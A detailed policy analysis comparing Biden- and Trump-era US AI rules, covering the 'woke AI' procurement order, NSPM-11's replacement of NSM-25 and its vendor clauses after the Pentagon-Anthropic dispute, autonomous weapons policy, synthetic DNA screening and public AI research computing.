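On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed EO 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that models should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements, and the order lists DEI as an example of the "dogmas" to avoid. To justify the order, Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in the pictures it made.

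In December 2025, OMB issued purchasing instructions to carry out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors can largely satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

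Most people would accept truthfulness as a standard for government software. Neutrality is harder to judge, because people often disagree about whether an answer about race or climate is neutral. An order that names only one side's ideas as dogma gives vendors a reason to favor the other side. Letting vendors comply through disclosure reduces this risk, since officials don't have to grade every answer, but vendors could still lose a contract.

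Biden had also tried to influence models through federal purchasing, but Young only encouraged agencies to ask vendors for the results of tests for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". Trump made compliance with his principles a condition of sale.

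## The national security memorandum and its 2026 replacement

OMB's rules do not cover national security systems, the computer systems agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. Biden addressed those systems in NSM-25 and in a companion document issued the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, he also rescinded its "associated guidance".

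### Sixteen months in force

Trump could have rescinded NSM-25 much earlier, since on his first day he ordered a review of Biden's national security memoranda. The separate review of work done under EO 14110 could arguably have covered NSM-25 too, because that order had called for the memorandum.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet published with NSPM-11, calls NSM-25 an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The administration did not explain why it left such a burden in place for 16 months. Inertia probably explains part of the delay. Another likely reason is that the new administration shared many of NSM-25's goals, such as more computing power, faster purchasing and a lead over rivals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 then gave officials a new issue to address in a memorandum.

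It is unclear how much agencies did under NSM-25 in the meantime. Only a few tasks fell due before Biden left office, including appointing chief AI officers and forming a group to coordinate them. Trump's officials inherited most of the rest:

- **21 February 2025:** a State Department strategy for promoting international norms on AI.
- **22 April 2025:** each department's own rules for AI in national security systems.
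- **21 July 2025:** the first detailed reports to the president on what agencies had done.

Outsiders would have seen little of this even if agencies had done all of it, because the reports went to the president and inventories of risky uses went to the national security adviser. The framework did call for some public documents, including a yearly count of the safeguards that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had waived.

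Adoption of AI continued. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks. The military reportedly used it to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

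Those agreements came a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, so it is hard to believe that the memorandum was keeping advanced AI away from the military. In NSM-25, Biden told a procurement working group to help the government get "access to a wide range of AI systems" and to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete, yet the fact sheet also blames the memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

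### The two documents compared

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | "Accelerate responsible approval" of AI for national security systems | "Accelerate AI adoption", with frontier models available "without delay" | *Kept* |
| Testing | Realistic tests of each high-impact use, with independent review where practicable | Rigorous testing generally, with common methods and a test range | *Rewritten* |
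| Human accountability | Chain of command, plus governance boards and oversight officials | Chain of command | *Rewritten* and *narrowed* |
| Banned uses | Nine | Three | *Narrowed* |
| High-impact uses | Seven presumed kinds, with minimum safeguards | None listed, but a new policy due by 3 September 2026 | *Dropped*, with a replacement ordered |
| Civil liberties wording | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Civil liberties, the Constitution and the privacy of "American citizens" | *Narrowed* |
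| Allies and international work | Joint development and shared norms | Sharing findings about threatening foreign AI | *Narrowed* |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Update to the directive within 90 days, then yearly reviews | *Kept*, with a rewrite ordered |

Some phrases in Trump's memorandum closely resemble Biden's. Biden wanted military AI used within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and Trump praises "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Both presidents also use the word "responsible" when discussing speed.

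NSPM-11 also omits "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a phrase used throughout NSM-25, as well as "human rights", "international humanitarian" law and "discrimination". "Bias" appears only as "ideological bias". NSPM-11 is six pages long, while NSM-25 is more than 20 without its framework, so some detail would have been lost anyway, but length doesn't explain why the missing words cluster around rights and international law.

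### Banned and high-impact uses

The framework banned nine kinds of use. Two of the bans added little, since they covered only "unlawfully" suppressing speech or access to a lawyer and "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of race, religion and similar traits. A third barred agencies from profiling or tracking people solely because they had exercised their legal rights. The other six were more specific. Agencies could not use AI to:

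- detect someone's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting staff
- infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimate
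- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or to stop using them.

Trump's NSPM-11 bans the use of AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban on censorship overlaps with Biden's. The ban on surveillance covers only what is already unauthorised or illegal, and it is vaguer than the Biden framework's rule against tracking people for exercising their rights. Most of the framework's other bans, including the one on nuclear weapons, have no counterpart in the public text of NSPM-11. Other laws and policies may still forbid some of these uses, and the classified annex that Trump ordered could contain more bans.

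The framework placed a "high-impact" category below the banned uses. It defined this category much as OMB's rules for civilian agencies did, but added risks to national security. It presumed that seven kinds of activity were high-impact, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist and tracking people in real time by biometrics alone. Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out that agencies could still do all of these things if they put detailed guardrails in place.

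Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency had to weigh the system's benefits against its risks, check the data, test the system, train its operators and look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days.

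The change could weaken the checks on civilian casualty estimates. Suppose a targeting team uses software to estimate how many civilians are in a building before a strike. Under the framework, the team could rely on the software only if it had been rigorously tested for that purpose and trained people were responsible for the estimate. Under NSPM-11, the commander is still accountable and the software must still meet a general testing standard, but no public provision specifically covers casualty estimates. Whether the extra checks still apply depends on the Pentagon's own rules and the laws of war.

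Trump did order a replacement, giving OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, 90 days to issue a policy on AI in them that was as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21. Such a policy would bring back a high-impact category, probably with the weaker safeguards and narrower presumption that now apply to civilian agencies. Until the new policy took effect, no publicly known general government-wide rules of this kind applied to AI in national security systems. Departments may have kept their own rules, which NSPM-11 directs them to update once the new guidance is out, but the phrase "associated guidance" is vague enough to leave doubt about whether rules written under NSM-25 are still valid.

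### Testing, accountability and allies

Trump's NSPM-11 sets quite a demanding standard for testing. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not meant for. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

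Nguyen and Horowitz assess the 2026 memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden had routed the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and that Trump has brought it in-house. That is true of the general safety testing that Biden assigned to AISI, but NSM-25 expressly left the testing of systems for military and intelligence use to the agencies that wanted to use them. The attempt to give those agencies common methods and a place to run the tests is new. The main loss is the framework's instruction not to use a high-impact system that fails.

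Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees the two documents as consistent on accountability. Both hold people, particularly commanders, responsible for what AI does. Biden also required each agency to have an AI governance board, ways for staff to report misuse, and a privacy or oversight official who reported at least once a year, publicly where possible. NSPM-11 mentions none of these. Some of the official posts will remain because a statute requires privacy and civil liberties officers at certain agencies, but the president no longer directs those officers to monitor AI in particular.

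The civil liberties wording has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional rights and privacy protections also apply to noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot take those rights away, and NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to follow the Constitution and the law. But the wording could still affect practice, because an official who reads that commanders must protect citizens' privacy may take less care with a permanent resident's.

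Biden's memorandum gave allies a much larger role than NSPM-11 does. Biden told the Pentagon to study which countries could develop and use military AI jointly with the United States, and told the State Department to promote shared norms through the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies. His framework also required military uses of AI to follow the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had announced in November 2023. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the declaration. Its only task involving allies is for the State Department to develop a strategy for working with them against threatening foreign AI, partly by sharing what American intelligence agencies learn about it.

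### The autonomous weapons directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is older than either memorandum. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

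Biden's framework left weapons to this directive, so rescinding NSM-25 did not change the rules for them. Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until 3 September 2026 to issue an update and told the Pentagon to review it every year. (NSPM-11 calls Hegseth the secretary of war, after the department's secondary name since September 2025.)

Few people dispute that the directive needs revising. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the current version was finished shortly after the release of ChatGPT and before the boom that followed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not set specific testing protocols for AI. Horowitz says that the Pentagon had announced an update before Trump ordered one.

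Analysts disagree over how much the directive should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for a broader definition, under which software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, even if the drone that fires is quite simple. This would bring much more of the Pentagon's AI under the directive, while a looser rewrite could bring less of it under the directive. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war.

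Shanahan thought three months was enough time for modest changes but not to do a sweeping overhaul properly. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded systems into causing an accident.

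There was still no public sign of an updated directive in early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress has meanwhile started on its own rules.

The Pentagon is reorganising itself around these weapons without waiting for the rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for having the command working in its initial form.

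It is less clear what happened to the other documents due under NSPM-11 in September and October, which also included a plan for secure computing facilities and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. Some of these would not be public even if agencies delivered them on time, because the annex is secret and officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate".

### The vendor clauses

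Most of what is new in NSPM-11 concerns the companies that supply AI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits. Breaking Defense instead traces the dispute to Anthropic's questions about the reported use of Claude against Venezuela and Iran.

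Shanahan told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the three vendor clauses came from this dispute, and Horowitz agreed that they reflect it.

**Control of systems in use.** Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which the military depends. The clause ends with a condition about the government's "knowledge and approval", which could apply to all of these actions or only to modifying a system. In the fact sheet, it applies to all of them. Because the clause restricts capability, a company's promise not to use an off switch might not be enough. The requirement would be hard to meet with a model that runs on its developer's own servers.

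The argument for this rule is that troops who rely on a system in combat can't risk having it switched off, whether by the supplier over a disagreement in Washington or by an enemy who has hacked the supplier. But the rule also takes away a company's most effective way of enforcing any limit it has negotiated. The clause leaves open whether a model's trained refusal of certain requests would count as preventing use or just as how the product works.

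As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in the memorandum, including their work as subcontractors. Breaking Defense describes the clause as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. That is broader than the text, because one refusal would not obviously be a repeated pattern. The policies also include the bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance, so a company that helped an agency break them could in theory lose its contracts too.

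An agency head can grant an exception that lets the agency keep a supplier for up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The NSA may need one, since it uses Anthropic's Mythos. Waivers under Biden's framework instead let an agency skip a safeguard.

The 2026 replacement requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Biden had also wanted competition, mostly for choice and a healthy market. Trump's version also prevents any supplier from using its position to dictate terms. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the clauses are mainly meant to address dependence on single suppliers.

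None of the three alters a contract by itself. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to carry out the policy company by company, and that she was waiting to see what it "looks like in a clause". Shanahan suggested that if the government lost to Anthropic in court, it could cancel the contracts again on the basis of NSPM-11. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work.

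Nguyen points out that the clauses establish the government's control of a system once it is in use, but not whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" use means when the law is unclear. Anthropic had tried to settle this for two uses by writing limits into its contract. Under NSPM-11, the executive branch will normally decide for itself unless a court or Congress steps in. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law.

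### Three readings of NSPM-11

EPIC believes that Trump removed the guardrails, and the public documents support much of this. Biden's framework gave agencies a list of forbidden uses and a set of steps to follow. NSPM-11 contains only a limited version of the list and nothing like the steps. EPIC published its criticism four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, before the replacement policy was due, so its claim that nothing protects people's rights could become outdated. Only a fairly strict policy would restore what the framework had.

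Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside, and Shanahan did not see "a dramatic break". Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the memorandum in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The claim of continuity is convincing on adoption, testing and the principle that commanders answer for AI, but much less so on the banned uses and international law. Horowitz cautions that rules that depend on officials holding themselves accountable work only if those officials respect the limits set by Congress and the courts, and he doubts that many people expect this of the present White House.

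Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees both June 2026 directives as a turn towards caution. That is fair compared with the administration's 2025 statements, but it describes EO 14409 better than NSPM-11. Klare presents NSPM-11's testing requirements as a departure from earlier guidance, but Biden's framework already required testing, and so did Trump's own April 2025 rules for civilian agencies. He also counts protection against contractors "with their own agendas" among the new restraints, but this restrains the companies rather than the agencies that use the AI. The public rules for those agencies became looser the day Trump signed NSPM-11.

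## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Biden had tied the screening of synthetic DNA orders to federal research funding. Trump acted on this rule much sooner than on NSM-25. In May 2025 he gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace it. The new version took 18 months, and in the meantime many researchers did not know which rule applied to them.

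### Synthetic DNA and AI

Nucleic acid synthesis means making DNA, or the related molecule RNA, to order. A researcher sends a supplier the desired sequence of nucleotides, the molecule's chemical units, and receives the finished molecule. Some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. Vaccine and drug researchers routinely use synthetic DNA, but it can also let someone rebuild a virus without a sample of it.

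*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces official concern to 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome, 78 of its roughly 185,000 units, using an invented company name and having it delivered to a London house.

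AI adds to the concern because a language model could help more people make a known pathogen, while a model trained on biological data could help design a worse one (Hopkins, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*). Either way, someone still has to turn the design into physical material, which is why *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint.

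AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025 a team including scientists from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening software. According to Epstein and colleagues, the team then helped develop a patch that caught 97% of the malicious orders in a second test.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers make two checks, starting with the sequence. Under Biden's rule, software compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides with known organisms to find the closest match. If that was a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier treated the stretch as a "sequence of concern", unless the identical sequence also appeared in an unregulated organism (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). Checking shorter stretches catches more but also produces more false alarms, which a specialist has to investigate.

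In the second check, a supplier confirms who is ordering and, for a sequence of concern, whether that customer has a legitimate use for it. Warning signs include an odd method of payment or delivery and a purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job.

Both checks can miss a dangerous sequence if someone splits it into pieces and orders them from different companies, because no company sees the whole sequence. Hopkins proposes that a NIST-accredited third party collect reports of suspicious orders from all suppliers. Suppliers would not see each other's orders, which would protect customers' trade secrets.

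Epstein and colleagues describe a May 2024 test in which researchers asked 38 companies for disguised DNA that a skilled person could have used to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six were willing to supply it, including 12 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the companies approved the orders for that reason, the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger, but it suggests that a trusted name can help a customer get an order approved.

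### Biden's framework

Suppliers began voluntarily screening orders in the early 2000s, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary guidance in 2010. Trump's first administration began reviewing that guidance in 2018 and asked for public comments in August 2020. HHS finished the revision in October 2023, under Biden.

In EO 14110, issued the same month, Biden sought to make this advice a condition of federal funding. He told OSTP to write a screening framework and funding agencies to require it. NIST was to write the technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was to develop ways of testing whether the screening worked.

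OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and a revised version in September. It required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives two due dates, 26 April 2025 for the basic checks and 13 October 2026, when suppliers would also have had to start checking stretches as short as 50 nucleotides and looking for short pieces that a customer could join together.

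The framework's weak point was verification, because suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement in which the company "self-attests" that it complies. NIST and Homeland Security were supposed to provide a better check, but Epstein and colleagues found that neither had finished its tasks when Trump revoked EO 14110. NIST, which had helped write an international standard for synthetic DNA published in 2024, continued developing benchmarks for screening software after the revocation.

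### Eighteen months without a clear rule

The revocation left the framework in place but, according to Mehta and Hopkins, called its standing into question. The first starting date, 26 April 2025, passed, and nine days later Trump signed EO 14292.

That order is mostly about gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of allowing such work with "insufficient levels of oversight". Screening therefore moved from an order on AI to one on laboratory safety, and Trump could present it as a correction of Biden's policy. He wanted more screening, with enforcement and a plan to extend it to research without federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, welcomed the part on screening in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research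 Holds Promise*, but warned that the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

Specialists disagreed about whether the order rescinded the existing framework. Epstein and colleagues write that Trump rescinded it, while the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as still in place until OSTP revised it. The order's wording supports the review, because it directs OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early August 2025. HHS likewise said on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow.

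In practice, the confusion mattered more than the legal answer. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they weren't sure which rules applied. Some thought the framework had also replaced the 2023 HHS guidance, which would have meant that neither applied. No agency appears to have penalised a university or supplier under the framework, and there was no official method for checking compliance.

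Meanwhile, the administration endorsed screening again in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan said that every institution with federal research funding should have to use suppliers with robust screening, and that the government should enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also called for OSTP to bring government and industry together to set up data sharing among suppliers, to help them spot malicious customers. Hopkins saw data sharing as an answer to split orders, which Biden's framework had not fully dealt with.

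But by June 2026 the government had published neither the new framework nor the strategy for privately funded research, which had been due in November 2025. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts stalled biosecurity policy work at HHS, which probably explains part of the delay. Opposition to the policy is an unlikely cause, because the president and his AI advisers had both asked for a stricter version.

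For these 18 months, the White House supported screening more explicitly than almost any other measure begun under EO 14110, but there was less of a working rule than if Trump had left the framework alone. Careful suppliers kept screening. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* still told customers to expect stricter screening of short sequences from October 2026.

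### The policy of November 2026

The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. The table draws on two summaries of the policy, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which was written for research institutions.

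| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Same |
| How a supplier qualifies | By its own statement | By using a screening service that NIST has verified and meeting the other conditions for a public HHS list |
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Manufacturer checks the buyer | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
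| Keeping records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Start | April 2025 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

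None of this yet restricts what researchers can buy. At the end of November 2026, the CITI Program was still advising institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. NIST has to write its standards and verify the screeners before any restriction takes effect, and its duties depend on "the availability of funding".

Officials *revived* screening and *rewrote* it in a stronger form, so inertia cannot explain its survival. But the change of administration was not a hard test of whether screening could survive a hostile government, because Trump's first administration had itself started revising the guidance. Fear of AI probably also helped. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration was rebuilding biosecurity work it had earlier cut, as concern grew that AI could enable biological attacks.

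### What biosecurity researchers think

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises specialists' comments on the new policy from a report in the journal *Science*. Most of the specialists like the policy's direction but worry about its gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

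Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test of suppliers, thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but objects that someone could still gather shorter pieces from several companies and that the policy does not cover anyone without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to take back machines already in laboratories. She also notes that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

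Epstein and colleagues describe a more sceptical group that doubts much screening is needed and considers the requirements largely for show, because universities already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That is a reasonable point about a university with a working safety committee, but it doesn't apply to a customer who only pretends to belong to one, which identity checks are meant to detect.

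How much the limit to federal funding matters depends on how many customers have such funding. No official figures exist, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA do. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it simplest to screen everybody. But a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a would-be attacker would look for such a company.

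### Suppliers and Congress

Many DNA suppliers want a law requiring them to screen orders, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills that would do this. In June 2026, leaders of American suppliers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

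Their position makes commercial sense. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily while the specialists who investigate flagged orders remain expensive, so companies that screen are at a disadvantage against those that don't. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage and could offer some protection from liability. It would also suit large companies better than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that established suppliers could shape the rules to keep competitors out. They suggest clear public standards and a bigger market in screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

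Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in the United States to verify customers and screen orders against a Commerce Department list of dangerous sequences. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) dates the House bill to 31 August and lists it in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

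Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think a US screening law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers that wanted to keep their American customers would have to screen too.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and Congress to pass the merged bill early in its next term, partly because a later president can revise the November policy. Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

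## Public computing, safety research and data centre sites

Biden also supported AI development and research by giving academics access to computing power, backing research on making AI systems dependable, and offering federal land for data centres. Trump shared most of these aims, so they were never in much danger, but the conditions Biden attached to the land were more vulnerable.

### Computing power for academics

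Work on large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) partly fills this gap by giving researchers and teachers access to computers, data, models and software from federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 because EO 14110 required it to. The partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

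When Trump revoked EO 14110, a second presidential instruction still supported the pilot. In NSM-25, the White House had told NSF to use the pilot, and any successor, to provide computing power to "a diverse array of actors" who would otherwise lack it, including universities, non-profits, independent researchers and trusted foreign collaborators. That instruction lasted until June 2026.

By then Trump also supported the pilot. The Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, recommends getting researchers more computing power and models from leading companies, and building a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the programme. Trump's advisers also wanted NAIRR to help create a financial market for computing power. Large cloud companies often demand long contracts that academics and startups can't afford. A market like those for commodities would let these buyers purchase smaller amounts as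 needed.

Robusto had thought the pilot might take no new projects, but it grew. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, a copy of an NSF notice from September 2025, reports more than 400 research teams. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, puts the total a year later at about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. The later count includes educators, so the two aren't quite comparable, but the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* separately reports over 800 research projects. The number of private partners barely changed, at 28 in 2025 and "over 25" in 2026.

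The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF was late in arranging a successor. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) gave would-be operators until 4 February 2026 to submit full proposals. The pilot kept going, and on 1 September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The operations centre will build a single website for requesting resources, train users, and take over the parts of the pilot worth keeping.

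That averages $7 million a year, which is not much for a national programme. According to GrantExec's listing of the grant, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money pays for operations and coordination but not for research or infrastructure. Agencies and companies still have to provide the computing power, so academics who want to study AI independently will partly depend on what AI companies choose to give them.

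NSF kept the research resource and made it more stable. Officials had to run a competition and sign a new award, so inertia can't explain its survival. But the programme is cheap, the companies support it and neither party opposed it, so its survival is weak evidence of how well it works.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, continues related work. In NSM-25, Biden had told the department, its national laboratories, the military and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities. He also gave the department 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale AI across linked systems and data sources. In NSPM-11, Trump extended the Genesis Mission by telling the energy secretary to use it to develop AI for national security. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of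 the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the NAIRR operations centre is also aligned with the Genesis Mission. The laboratories already had supercomputers and scientific data, and would probably have pursued something like the mission under any president.

### Research on interpretable and controllable AI

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model produced a particular output. If a model that analyses satellite images labels a ship as hostile, an officer needs to know whether the model recognised the ship's weapons or merely learned that ships in that stretch of water are usually hostile. Related research aims to make models robust and controllable, two of the qualities that NSPM-11 requires of AI for national security.

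Both administrations supported this work but gave different reasons for it. Biden's stated policy in NSM-25 was to build partnerships with institutions "capable of advancing research related to AI safety, security, and trustworthiness", citing the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse. The Action Plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness doesn't use the word "safety". Trump's advisers argued there that experts often can't explain a model's output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

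They made three recommendations:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, should lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with help from CAISI and NSF.
- The next national plan for AI research should give these subjects priority.
- Agencies and universities should hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

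Bullock welcomed all three as useful for the security of frontier AI, but warned that the Plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Companies and other groups had also asked for such research, and CSET lists it among the requests that the Plan took up from prominent respondents to the government's consultation.

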